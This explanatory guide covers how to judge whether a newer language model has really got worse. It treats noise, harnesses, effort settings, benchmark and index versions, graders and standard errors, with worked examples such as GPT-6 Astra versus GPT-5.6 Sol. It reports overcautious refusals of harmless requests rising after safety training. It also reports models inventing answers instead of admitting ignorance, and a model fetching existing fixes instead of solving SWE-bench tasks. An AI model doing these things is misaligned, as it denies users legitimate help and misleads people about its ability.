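# How to tell whether a newer AI model has really got worse, and whether safety training is the cause

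## What it means for a newer model to be worse

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers release new versions every few months, and testers compare each version with the previous one by putting the same questions to both and reporting the two scores. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, calls this comparison the most routine evaluation in the development of such models.

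A capability regression, in the strict sense, means that a newer version of a model can no longer do, under fair conditions, what the older version could do. Much of the work of identifying one is establishing that the conditions were fair. Newer versions usually score higher. When one scores lower, say 68% on a test where the old version scored 70%, it may have lost ability, but the drop can also come from chance, a change in the test, or the model declining questions it could still answer.

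### How a version comes about

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developers then adapt the base model to its purpose in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as the result of a calculation. Safety training, which aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or behave as its developer intends, mostly happens during post-training and uses the same techniques.

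The developer then builds the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. Updates continue after release, so a "new version" can mean new weights or old weights in a changed product. A user who sees only the product may be unable to tell which.

Few developers publish the steps between one version of a model and the next. The Swiss institutions behind the open model family Apertus do, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built version 1.5 from version 1.0. They continued pretraining from the old weights, adding images and audio to the text. They then used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and preference alignment, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained the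 smaller of the two models, which has 8 billion weights, on a published charter of principles in one further stage. After each stage, they saved a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights at that point, and scored it.

### How testers score a version

The most common way to measure a model is with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known right answers. The score is the share the model gets right. When a request has no single right answer, people can compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Sites such as Chatbot Arena combine these votes into a rating for each model, typically a Bradley–Terry score, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will be preferred to the other. A composite index averages many benchmarks into one number.

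An average can rise while some of its parts fall. These are scores that Xu and colleagues report for the larger Apertus 1.5 model, with 70 billion weights:

| Score (%) | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | After preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 benchmarks | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.1 | 72.0 | 77.2 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
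| MATH (competition mathematics) | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |

The last training stage raised the average score by 5.9 points but lowered the BBH score by 8.5. Someone who uses the model for tasks like those in BBH has reason to call the later checkpoint worse, even though its average is higher.

A newer model can also improve overall but get worse in places within a single benchmark. Cacioli gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, to Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall. It was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%, and its score fell in physics, one of the four subjects tested. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but lower in law, although the number of questions on which it was reliably worse was no larger than shuffling the version labels could produce. All four models were small, so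 the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a claim that a newer model is worse is incomplete unless it specifies the task and the questions.

### Six explanations of a lower score

When a newer version scores lower, at least six things can be behind it. The examples are invented.

- Lost ability: the new version gets long divisions wrong that the old one got right, however the tester words them and however long the model may work.
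- Noise, the part of a score difference that would appear even if the two versions were equally able: the new version gets four fewer questions right on Monday and three more on Tuesday.
- A changed test setup: between the two runs someone lowered the limit on answer length, and the scoring program marks the new version's unfinished answers wrong.
- A saturated or contaminated benchmark: the old version had met half the test questions in its training data, and the new one, trained on cleaner data, had not.
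- Changed behaviour: the new version knows which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed, but refuses to answer because the question resembles a request for a poison.
- A serving fault: the weights are sound, but a third of the company's servers run them with a wrong setting and return garbled text.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models, and a drop from 98% to 97% may come from a few questions with a wrong answer key. Of the six explanations, only lost ability is a capability regression. Several can apply at once, so a two-point drop may be half setup and half real loss. Any of the other five can also hide a real loss as easily as it can look like one.

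Most scores rose from Apertus 1.0 to 1.5, but Xu and colleagues report a drop on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether one sentence follows from another. The smaller model fell from 47.0% to 43.8% and the larger from 47.1% to 42.3%. A fall at both sizes makes noise a less likely explanation. The published scores still don't show whether the models lost ability, because XNLI may not measure much ability, at least as the team ran it. Google's Gemma 4 31B beats the larger Apertus 1.5 by 14 points on MMLU but scores only 40.5% on XNLI, lower than both versions of Apertus.

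### The statistics, on one small example

Noise is worth estimating early, because without an estimate nobody can tell whether a newer model's lower score reflects a real drop. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of possible questions, much as a thousand voters in a poll are a sample of the electorate. The benchmark score is therefore an estimate of the score on the whole pool, and another equally good set of questions would have been a little easier or harder. Models also tend to give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which adds a second source of error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that the first source drops out if only the specific questions matter, as in a driving test with a published question list. Most benchmarks are meant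 to measure more than performance on their specific questions, so the first source still applies to them.

Take a benchmark of 200 questions on which the old version gets 140 right, or 70%. The standard error is the typical size of the random error in such a score. For questions marked right or wrong,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. Here that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points. With one answer per question, the formula covers both sources of error. Halving the error takes four times as many questions: on 800 it would be 1.6 points.

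A confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repetitions, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured score, which here is about 6.4 points, giving a range from 63.6% to 76.4%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the method, since any one interval either contains the true value or does not, and that the rate holds only if every assumption behind the calculation does. In language-model testing the assumptions often fail. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing models, reports that most published scores come with no error bar. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical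 testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, which would make the correct standard errors roughly twice the reported ones.

The new version gets 136 of 200 right, or 68%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. If each version had answered a separate random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.2² + 3.3²), or about 4.6 points, and the observed drop is less than half of that. Comparing the versions question by question on the same set usually makes the standard error smaller.

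A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses the null hypothesis that the two models are equally accurate and the alternative that the newer or modified one is less accurate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and everything else the calculation assumes, were true. Here p is 0.33 in a one-sided test, which counts only drops as extreme, and 0.67 in a two-sided test, which also counts equally large gains. The one-sided test suits the question "has it got worse?", provided that the tester chose it before seeing the scores.

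By convention, a result counts as significant when p is at most 0.05, a threshold that Kübler and colleagues note has no deeper meaning. If nothing has changed, 5% of tests will still show a decline, and the chance of at least one such false alarm grows with the number of benchmarks. With 37 independent tests on two equally able versions, that chance is 85%, so there is reason for suspicion when a critic presents only the one benchmark that fell.

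Power is the probability that a test detects a decline of a given size when the decline is real. The one-sided test would flag a decline only if the new version scored 62% or lower on the 200 questions. It would flag a true two-point decline about 11% of the time, a five-point decline about 28% of the time, and even a ten-point decline only about two-thirds of the time. Miller calculates that, under favourable assumptions, a paired, two-sided test requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference with 80% power. By the same formula, detecting a two-point difference requires about 2,200.

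### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no decline"

A test with 11% power to detect a two-point decline will miss a real one almost nine times in ten, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the model hasn't got worse. The confidence interval in the example runs from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 7, and the data are compatible with everything in that range, including a serious regression. Halsey (2025) reports in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, that around half of scientific papers make the mistake of presenting a non-significant result as if it showed no effect.

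To show that a new version has not declined, Halsey advises deciding in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then checking whether the data exclude anything larger. If the limit is three points, a two-point drop on 200 questions does not settle the matter, because at the usual 5% level the data cannot exclude a decline of up to 9.6 points. Even if the two versions had tied exactly, each would have had to answer about 1,260 questions to exclude a decline of three points.

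Large tests have the reverse problem, because they can detect drops that few users would notice. By pooling several benchmarks and comparing answers question by question, Kübler and colleagues could attribute drops as small as 0.3 points to a real change. To avoid this problem, *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, counts a drop as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum set beforehand.

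Statistical significance also rules out only one of the six explanations. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value is evidence against the whole set of assumptions behind the test, but doesn't show which one is false. If someone reduced the maximum answer length between runs, the p-value may be tiny even if the model's ability hasn't changed.

### Whether ability fell, and whether safety training caused it

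Blaming safety training for a decline, as people often do, requires evidence beyond the decline itself, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways at once. Between Apertus 1.0 and 1.5, the developers changed the training data, added two kinds of input, quadrupled the length of text the model can take in, and rebuilt the later stages of training. Comparing only the two finished models can't show which of these changes lowered a score.

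Comparing scores from successive checkpoints helps narrow down the cause of a change, but it can't isolate the effect of safety training. During the alignment stages of the smaller Apertus model, the average score on 37 benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 55.0%, while refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose sharply. Safety training could still have reduced some capabilities. The first of those stages taught a good deal besides safety, including tool use, which improved by 13 points, and gains like that could hide a loss elsewhere. Measuring the alignment tax, the capability lost because of safety or alignment training, requires an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one ingredient of the training and keeps the rest the same. An ablation can find a loss even when the newer version beats the older one on every benchmark, or no loss when the newer version has plainly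 got worse.

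## Making sure the two scores measure the same thing

A significance test can't show whether a score fell because the model got weaker or because the test setup changed, so the tester has to compare the two setups first and rerun one of the model versions if they differ.

Much of the test setup is in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and handles prompts, tools, limits on turns, and answer extraction. The table lists tools and limits separately because testers often change one without the other. The examples are invented.

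| What to hold fixed | How a change can produce a false decline |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The old score came from a stronger internal build, the new one from the model on sale. |
| Harness | The new harness deletes the model's earlier notes when a task runs long. |
| Tools | The old version could look up solutions on the web and the new one could not. |
| Reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) | The old version ran at its highest setting, the new one at its default. |
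| Token and time limits (a token is a word or part of one) | A lower limit cuts off answers that the new version would have finished. |
| Grader (whoever or whatever marks the answers) | The new grader rejects correct answers in a format that the old one accepted. |
| Benchmark version | The maintainers removed the easiest questions, which lowers every model's score. |
| Index version | A composite index took in harder tests between the two releases. |

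### The index changed and the models did not

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, averages about ten benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. On release day it found that both models scored 61, as quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 61.2 for Astra and 60.9 for Sol on version 4.1.1 of the index. The day after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 4.2, on which Astra led by 4 points. By 9 September it was using version 4.3, on which Astra led by 53 to 47, according to its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

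Both totals fell along the way, so comparing scores from different versions can suggest a decline that never happened. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) reports that Sol scored 59 on version 4.1 in July. Comparing that 59 with Astra's 53 would suggest a six-point drop, but Astra leads by six on a common version. Sol's score on the company's separate Coding Agent Index fell further, from 80 in July to 65 when Astra came out and 55 six days later.

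Under the weights that Artificial Analysis published for version 4.3, most of Astra's six-point lead over Sol comes from two measures. Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which models carry out computing tasks by typing commands, counts for 10% of the total score. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%, which adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead. The rate at which a model invents an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know counts for 5%. The rate was 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra, which adds another 2.1 points.

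Version 4.1.1 already counted the fall in invented answers, which was worth 1.6 points at a weight of 4%. Since Astra's lead was then only 0.3 points, its other results must have reduced that lead by about 1.3. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* lists the tests on which Astra did worse than Sol: paid office work, banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents.

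Within a week, Artificial Analysis had changed or dropped all four tests. According to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it raised the time limit for marking scientific code from 60 to 300 seconds because slow but correct programs had been counted as failures. It also corrected the answer key of the long-document test, changed how it calculates the office-work ratings and dropped the banking test. A short marking limit or a wrong answer key can produce a false decline, so some of Astra's early losses may not have been real. The totals alone can't show how much of Astra's later lead came from repairs and how much from the choice of new tests.

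Artificial Analysis says it had been building the changes for months and had held them back to keep the index stable through several launches. Commenters on the forum Hacker News suspected that the tie prompted the update, but they had no evidence about motive. One of them pointed out that revising a test only after results that look wrong biases it, whatever the motive, and that a fixed schedule of updates would avoid this. Astra's gains and losses cancelled out under the earlier set of weights, which produced the tie at 61. Astra leads 53 to 47 under a newer set, chosen by people who already knew about the tie.

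A difference on a single benchmark is more convincing when different testers and harnesses produce similar results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis found Astra 19 points ahead of Sol both in a minimal harness and in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and OpenAI measured a 21-point lead in its own run. On DeepSWE, another programming test, the result depends on the tester. Artificial Analysis found Astra four points behind Sol, at 68% to 72%, which would suggest a coding regression, while OpenAI found it slightly ahead, at 74.1% to 72.7%.

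### A lower rating after half as many turns

The clearest decline in the September figures is on GDPval-AA v2. In this test, models produce documents, spreadsheets and other work for tasks from 44 occupations, and a panel of language models judges which of two submissions is better. Artificial Analysis turns the verdicts into ratings. Astra's rating was about 45 points lower than Sol's, so the judges would prefer Sol's work roughly 56% of the time. At launch, TNW reported a drop of about 80 points, nearly half of which disappeared when Artificial Analysis revised its ratings.

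Astra also took far fewer turns, where a turn is one message from the model and any tool use that goes with it. It averaged 24 per task, against 45 for Sol and 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The harness allows 250, so the limit can hardly explain the difference. Astra and Sol both ran at the "max" effort setting, but Astra, the newer model, took about half as many turns.

The rating therefore supports the claim that the judges liked Astra's work slightly less than Sol's when Artificial Analysis ran Astra at max effort in that harness. It doesn't establish that Astra can't do what Sol did. A tester could test this by telling Astra to check and revise its work until it had used about 45 turns, then having the same panel judge it again. If the gap closed, that would show that Astra has the ability but stops too early by default.

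Stopping early may also be harmless. In the Coding Agent Index, Astra used a third as many tokens per task as Sol and scored 7 points higher. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from office projects that last several weeks, Astra's rating was about 90 points above Sol's, although its rating for presentation fell. If the GDPval-AA judges give presentation a lot of weight, weaker presentation could explain part of the drop there.

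Effort settings can create a false decline within a single index version too. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. GPT-5.6 Sol* gives scores for both models at every setting, and Sol ranges from 28 with reasoning off to 47 at max. Astra scores 46 at low effort. A company that replaced Sol at max with Astra at low would measure a one-point decline, though Astra is ahead at every setting the two share. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that some agent tools choose or adjust the effort themselves, so the tester may not control it. It is safer to report the turns and tokens each version used as well as the name of the setting.

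### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, whose rules the player has to work out by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran Astra in two harnesses at six effort settings. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long, a technique called compaction. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

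| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The best scores are 37 points apart. Effort affects scores a great deal in one harness and hardly at all in the other. In the Standard harness, low effort scored lower than no effort.

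OpenAI had already explained the mechanism in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after Sol scored only 7.8%. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it needed a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its products do. ARC Prize still wants a common minimal interface so that it can compare different companies' models on equal terms, but it now publishes both results.

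Either harness works for a regression check if both versions run in it. Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later corrected Astra's figure to 62.7%, its score in the Standard harness. The mismatch exaggerated a gain in this case, but it can just as easily make a newer model look worse. If Astra's successor scored 80% in the Standard harness, it would appear to have dropped about 20 points from Astra's headline figure, even though it had gained about 17 points in the same harness.

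Using the same harness for both versions can still put one at a disadvantage. Suppose the old version writes its plans in its visible replies, while the new one keeps them in its private reasoning. A harness that discards private reasoning would then lower only the new version's score. Running both versions in a second harness that keeps the reasoning would reveal the problem.

Prompts are part of the harness too. For FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message asking for clean code and no needless test files, similar to instructions it uses in Codex. The footnote mentions the message only for Astra. If Sol ran without it, Astra's lead of 53.3% to 47.5% reflects both the message and any difference between the models.

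### Launch scores that changed within hours

OpenAI's published scores for Astra and its rivals changed repeatedly after the announcement. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page for the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test was 4.2% at 2:23 p.m. on launch day, 2% at 5:20 p.m., and 4.2% again by the following evening. Sol's rate went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

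On FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, Sol's score went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%, while Fable 5.1's went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages fit a test of 41 questions, so Sol's score probably changed by one answer each time, and Fable 5.1's first change was probably four answers. Some of the edits raised competitors' scores, including those of two Anthropic models that gained between one and two points on a medical test.

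An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the checkpoint, the scaffold (another word for harness) and the run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. Of these three sources of variation, only the differences between runs are noise, which averaging more runs reduces. Changing the checkpoint or the harness can shift every run in the same direction, and repeating the evaluation won't remove that shift.

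The hallucination figures suggest a change of the second kind. The two models' rates rose and fell together, and the gap between them hardly changed, from 8.0 points in the first copy to 7.4 in the later one. A change in the test that affected both models would produce this pattern. Comparing Sol's 9.4% from the later copy with Astra's 4.2% from the first would have understated the improvement by about a third.

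Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, while Astra's stayed far ahead. OpenAI told Fortune that it might restore the lower figure, because the higher one reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It has since done so, and in a footnote it attributes the 5.5% to a limit of 300 turns, which customers would not face at max effort. The two scores measure different things, and a reader needs to know the effort level and turn limit to tell what each one measures.

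OpenAI states that its "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", which would explain another revision. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the announcement gives 99.9%. These match ARC Prize's results for max and high effort respectively. Picking the best of several results raises a score even when the settings make no difference. If six runs of an unchanged model vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will average about 1.3 points above the typical run. A tester who compares one run of a new version with the best of six for the old one should therefore expect a small decline even when nothing has changed.

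Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University told Fortune that a company can rerun evaluations very quickly and that better numbers help its marketing. They also criticised the technical document published with Astra, which gives barely any detail about the hallucination test and omits the number of questions. Without that number, readers can't calculate a standard error. The change from 4.2% to 2% would be a difference of about four answers on a 200-question test, or 110 on a 5,000-question test.

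Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was less suspicious. He said that the checkpoint, effort, harness and grading are usually still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score. The archived pages fit either explanation, since a correction and a more flattering rerun look the same when only the number changes.

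### The machine as part of the test

In agentic tests, a model writes programs, runs them and installs software over many turns, so the computer it works on affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors. Its engineers had given each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends, and their system killed any task that exceeded this limit even for a moment. The leaderboard's machines allowed tasks to exceed it briefly.

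The engineers then ran the same Claude model, with the same harness and tasks, at six resource settings. These three tell most of the story:

| Resources per task | Machine errors | Change in success rate from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly as recommended | 5.8% | none |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | up 6 points (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the allowance prevented crashes but barely raised the score, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. With a larger allowance still, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because the model could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-science packages, and on a small machine they run out of memory before writing any code. Other models avoid this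 by writing the mathematics from scratch. If a new version installs large packages and its predecessor didn't, it could therefore score lower than its predecessor on a small machine but not on a big one.

Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where models repair faults in existing software. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, based on ten attempts at each of 227 problems. The effect went in the same direction for the other Claude models it tried, though the size varied, and it hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but they didn't measure this. They advise being sceptical of any leaderboard difference below 3 points until the setups are documented and matched. That threshold comes mainly from one benchmark, and a tester whose machines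 have very tight or very generous resource limits would need a higher one.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0. They ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits, including eight hours per task, that didn't affect the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes ran out of time or output tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A limit that is high enough for one version may still cut off another, so testers should count how often each version reaches it.

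Internet access can affect a score more than what the model has memorized. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked the project's revision history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. An equally able newer version tested only under the stricter conditions could therefore score about 14 points below Opus 4.8's original result.

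### Graders and benchmark versions

Changing the grader usually moves scores less, but enough to matter when the suspected decline is small. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that marked three of its benchmarks and updated a fourth. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, and one rose by 2.7. A tester who has kept the old answers can easily correct for this by marking both versions' answers again with the same grader.

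Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark may take more work, because changes to the tasks can raise or lower scores. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench maintainers repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, two of them because every recent model solved them every time. Removing tasks that a model always solves lowers its score. A model that solves 60 of 100 tasks scores 60%, but if ten tasks that it always solves are removed, it solves 50 of 90, or 56%. Repairs tend to raise scores. After the maintainers changed 28 tasks for version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported successes on several that no model had solved before.

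Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions to show testers what they need to redo. If the first number changes, as from 3.0 to 4.0, the tasks or the machines have changed and both models need a new run. If the second number changes, only the marking has changed, so regrading the old answers is enough. If only the third changes, old scores remain valid. Other benchmarks and indexes number their versions differently, so the tester has to read the list of changes.

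### What a fair comparison should publish

A reader can check a comparison only if the tester publishes the setup along with the scores. The right-hand column shows what Artificial Analysis discloses about the GDPval-AA comparison of Astra and Sol.

| Item to publish | Astra and Sol on GDPval-AA |
|---|---|
| Exact models | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Harness and tools | Stirrup, an open-source harness, with a code sandbox and six tools |
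| Effort setting and work done | max for both; 24 and 45 turns per task |
| Limits | 250 turns per task; 10 minutes per command |
| Grader | a panel of three language models that compares pairs of submissions |
| Benchmark version and size | version 2; 220 tasks, one run of each |
| Index version and weight | version 4.3; 10% |

The minimum record also includes:

- how the tester arrived at each score: one run, an average, or the best of several settings
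- for agentic tests, the memory and processing power guaranteed to each task, and the level at which the system kills it
- how many attempts by each version ended in a machine error, a refusal or at a limit
- each version's result on every question, so that others can compare the two question by question
- for any score revised after publication, the old value, the new value and the reason for the change

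## Measuring how much a score moves when nothing has changed

A model's score changes from one run to the next even when the setup is fixed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three programming models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model ten times in every combination of two harnesses and two randomness settings. In all twelve setups, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. A developer who runs each version only once could therefore see a drop of several points even if the model hasn't changed.

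Those runs all used the same 500 tasks, so they measure how much a model's answers vary from run to run but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

### Questions, answers and the size of the error

A model may answer some questions correctly every time, others never, and the rest some of the time. Each question therefore has its own success rate. Differences in success rate from question to question produce the variance between questions. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard error of a score is the square root of its variance.) A question with a 60% success rate also gives a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, which produces within-question variance. For a success rate q it equals q × (1 − q), so it is 0.24 at 60% and zero at 0% or 100%. Miller combines the two:

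variance of the score = (variance between questions + average within-question variance / K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of answers the model gives to each. Raising K reduces only the part that comes from the answers, whereas raising n reduces both.

AIME, an American school mathematics contest often used to test language models, has 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 points. If a model scores 80% with one answer per question, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 points. A successor that gets 22 right instead of 24 has dropped 6.7 points, less than one standard error. Even 7.3 is only a rough figure, because the usual formula works badly on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it usually gives error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. For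 a model that got all 30 questions right, it would give a standard error of zero.

The benefit of collecting more answers depends on how much of the total variance of 0.16 lies within questions and how much lies between them. In a model of question difficulty that Wang found to fit real benchmarks well, each part is half the total, or 0.08. The table gives the resulting standard errors in points.

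| Questions | Answers to each | Error if the questions are a sample | Error if only these questions matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 7.3 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 10 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | unlimited | 5.2 | 0 |
| 300 | 1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

With 30 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the error from 7.3 to 5.4 points, and more answers can't bring it below 5.2. Spreading the same 300 answers over 300 questions would lower it to 2.3. People often mistakenly treat ten answers to each of 30 questions as 300 separate results, which gives an error of 2.3 points instead of the correct 5.4.

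The division differs between models and benchmarks, but a tester can measure it by running every question K times and recording the share q of correct answers to each question.

- The average within-question variance is the mean of q × (1 − q) over all questions, multiplied by K / (K − 1).
- The variance between questions is the variance of the q values, minus the average within-question variance divided by K.

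The subtraction matters because q is uncertain when K is small, and that uncertainty would otherwise count as a difference in difficulty between questions. Wang tried the calculation with five answers per question on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In a comparison of two models, omitting the subtraction made the estimate of the between-question part wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

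The even split also agrees fairly well with the repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified. It predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, both for a model that solves 34.4% of the 500 tasks and for one that solves 63.5%. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.5 for the first and 1.1 for the second.

Scores swing more on small contests. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three repeats of the whole test with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choice of words). Even with eight answers averaged per question, the small model Qwen3-1.7B scored 21.7%, 20.4% and 27.1% on a mathematics contest called HMMT25. Its average over four such contests varied much less, at 34.0%, 35.1% and 35.3%.

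*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds, with the largest on AIME. The upper end seems too high for a standard deviation. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when it has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The 15 may be the difference between the best and worst seeds.

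### Questions that share a passage

The formula above works only if the questions are unrelated. In a reading test, several questions often concern one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. The tester therefore learns less from five such questions than from five questions on five different passages.

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the tester multiplies the two distances from the average score. On a test with an average of 70%, two right answers on the same passage contribute 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, two wrong ones contribute 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and one of each contributes −0.21. Then

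clustered standard error = √(usual standard error² + 2 × sum of these products / n²)

If the passages make no difference, the positive and negative products roughly cancel and the usual standard error barely changes. If they do, the sum is positive and the standard error increases.

Suppose a 200-question test consists of 40 passages with five questions each, and the model scores 70%. The usual standard error is 3.2 points. If the model got either all five questions right or all five wrong on every passage, the test would in effect have 40 questions, and the standard error would be 7.2 points. For cases in between, the tester can multiply the usual error by √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ), where m is the number of questions per group and ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ at 0.3, the standard error is 4.8 points.

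Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual error | Clustered error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's 9,622 questions give about as much precision as 1,000 unrelated ones would. On RACE-H, where groups are small, the correction hardly matters.

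Many newer benchmarks generate their questions from templates, so their questions also come in groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 school mathematics problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in a fixed set of problems. When each problem came from a different template, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points from draw to draw. When the 100 problems were ten variants each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval was about as wide in both cases, but in the second it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

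Software tasks from the same project are much less alike than mathematics questions from the same template. Qiu puts ρ at about 0.04 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.74 for the mathematics templates. Even so, taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

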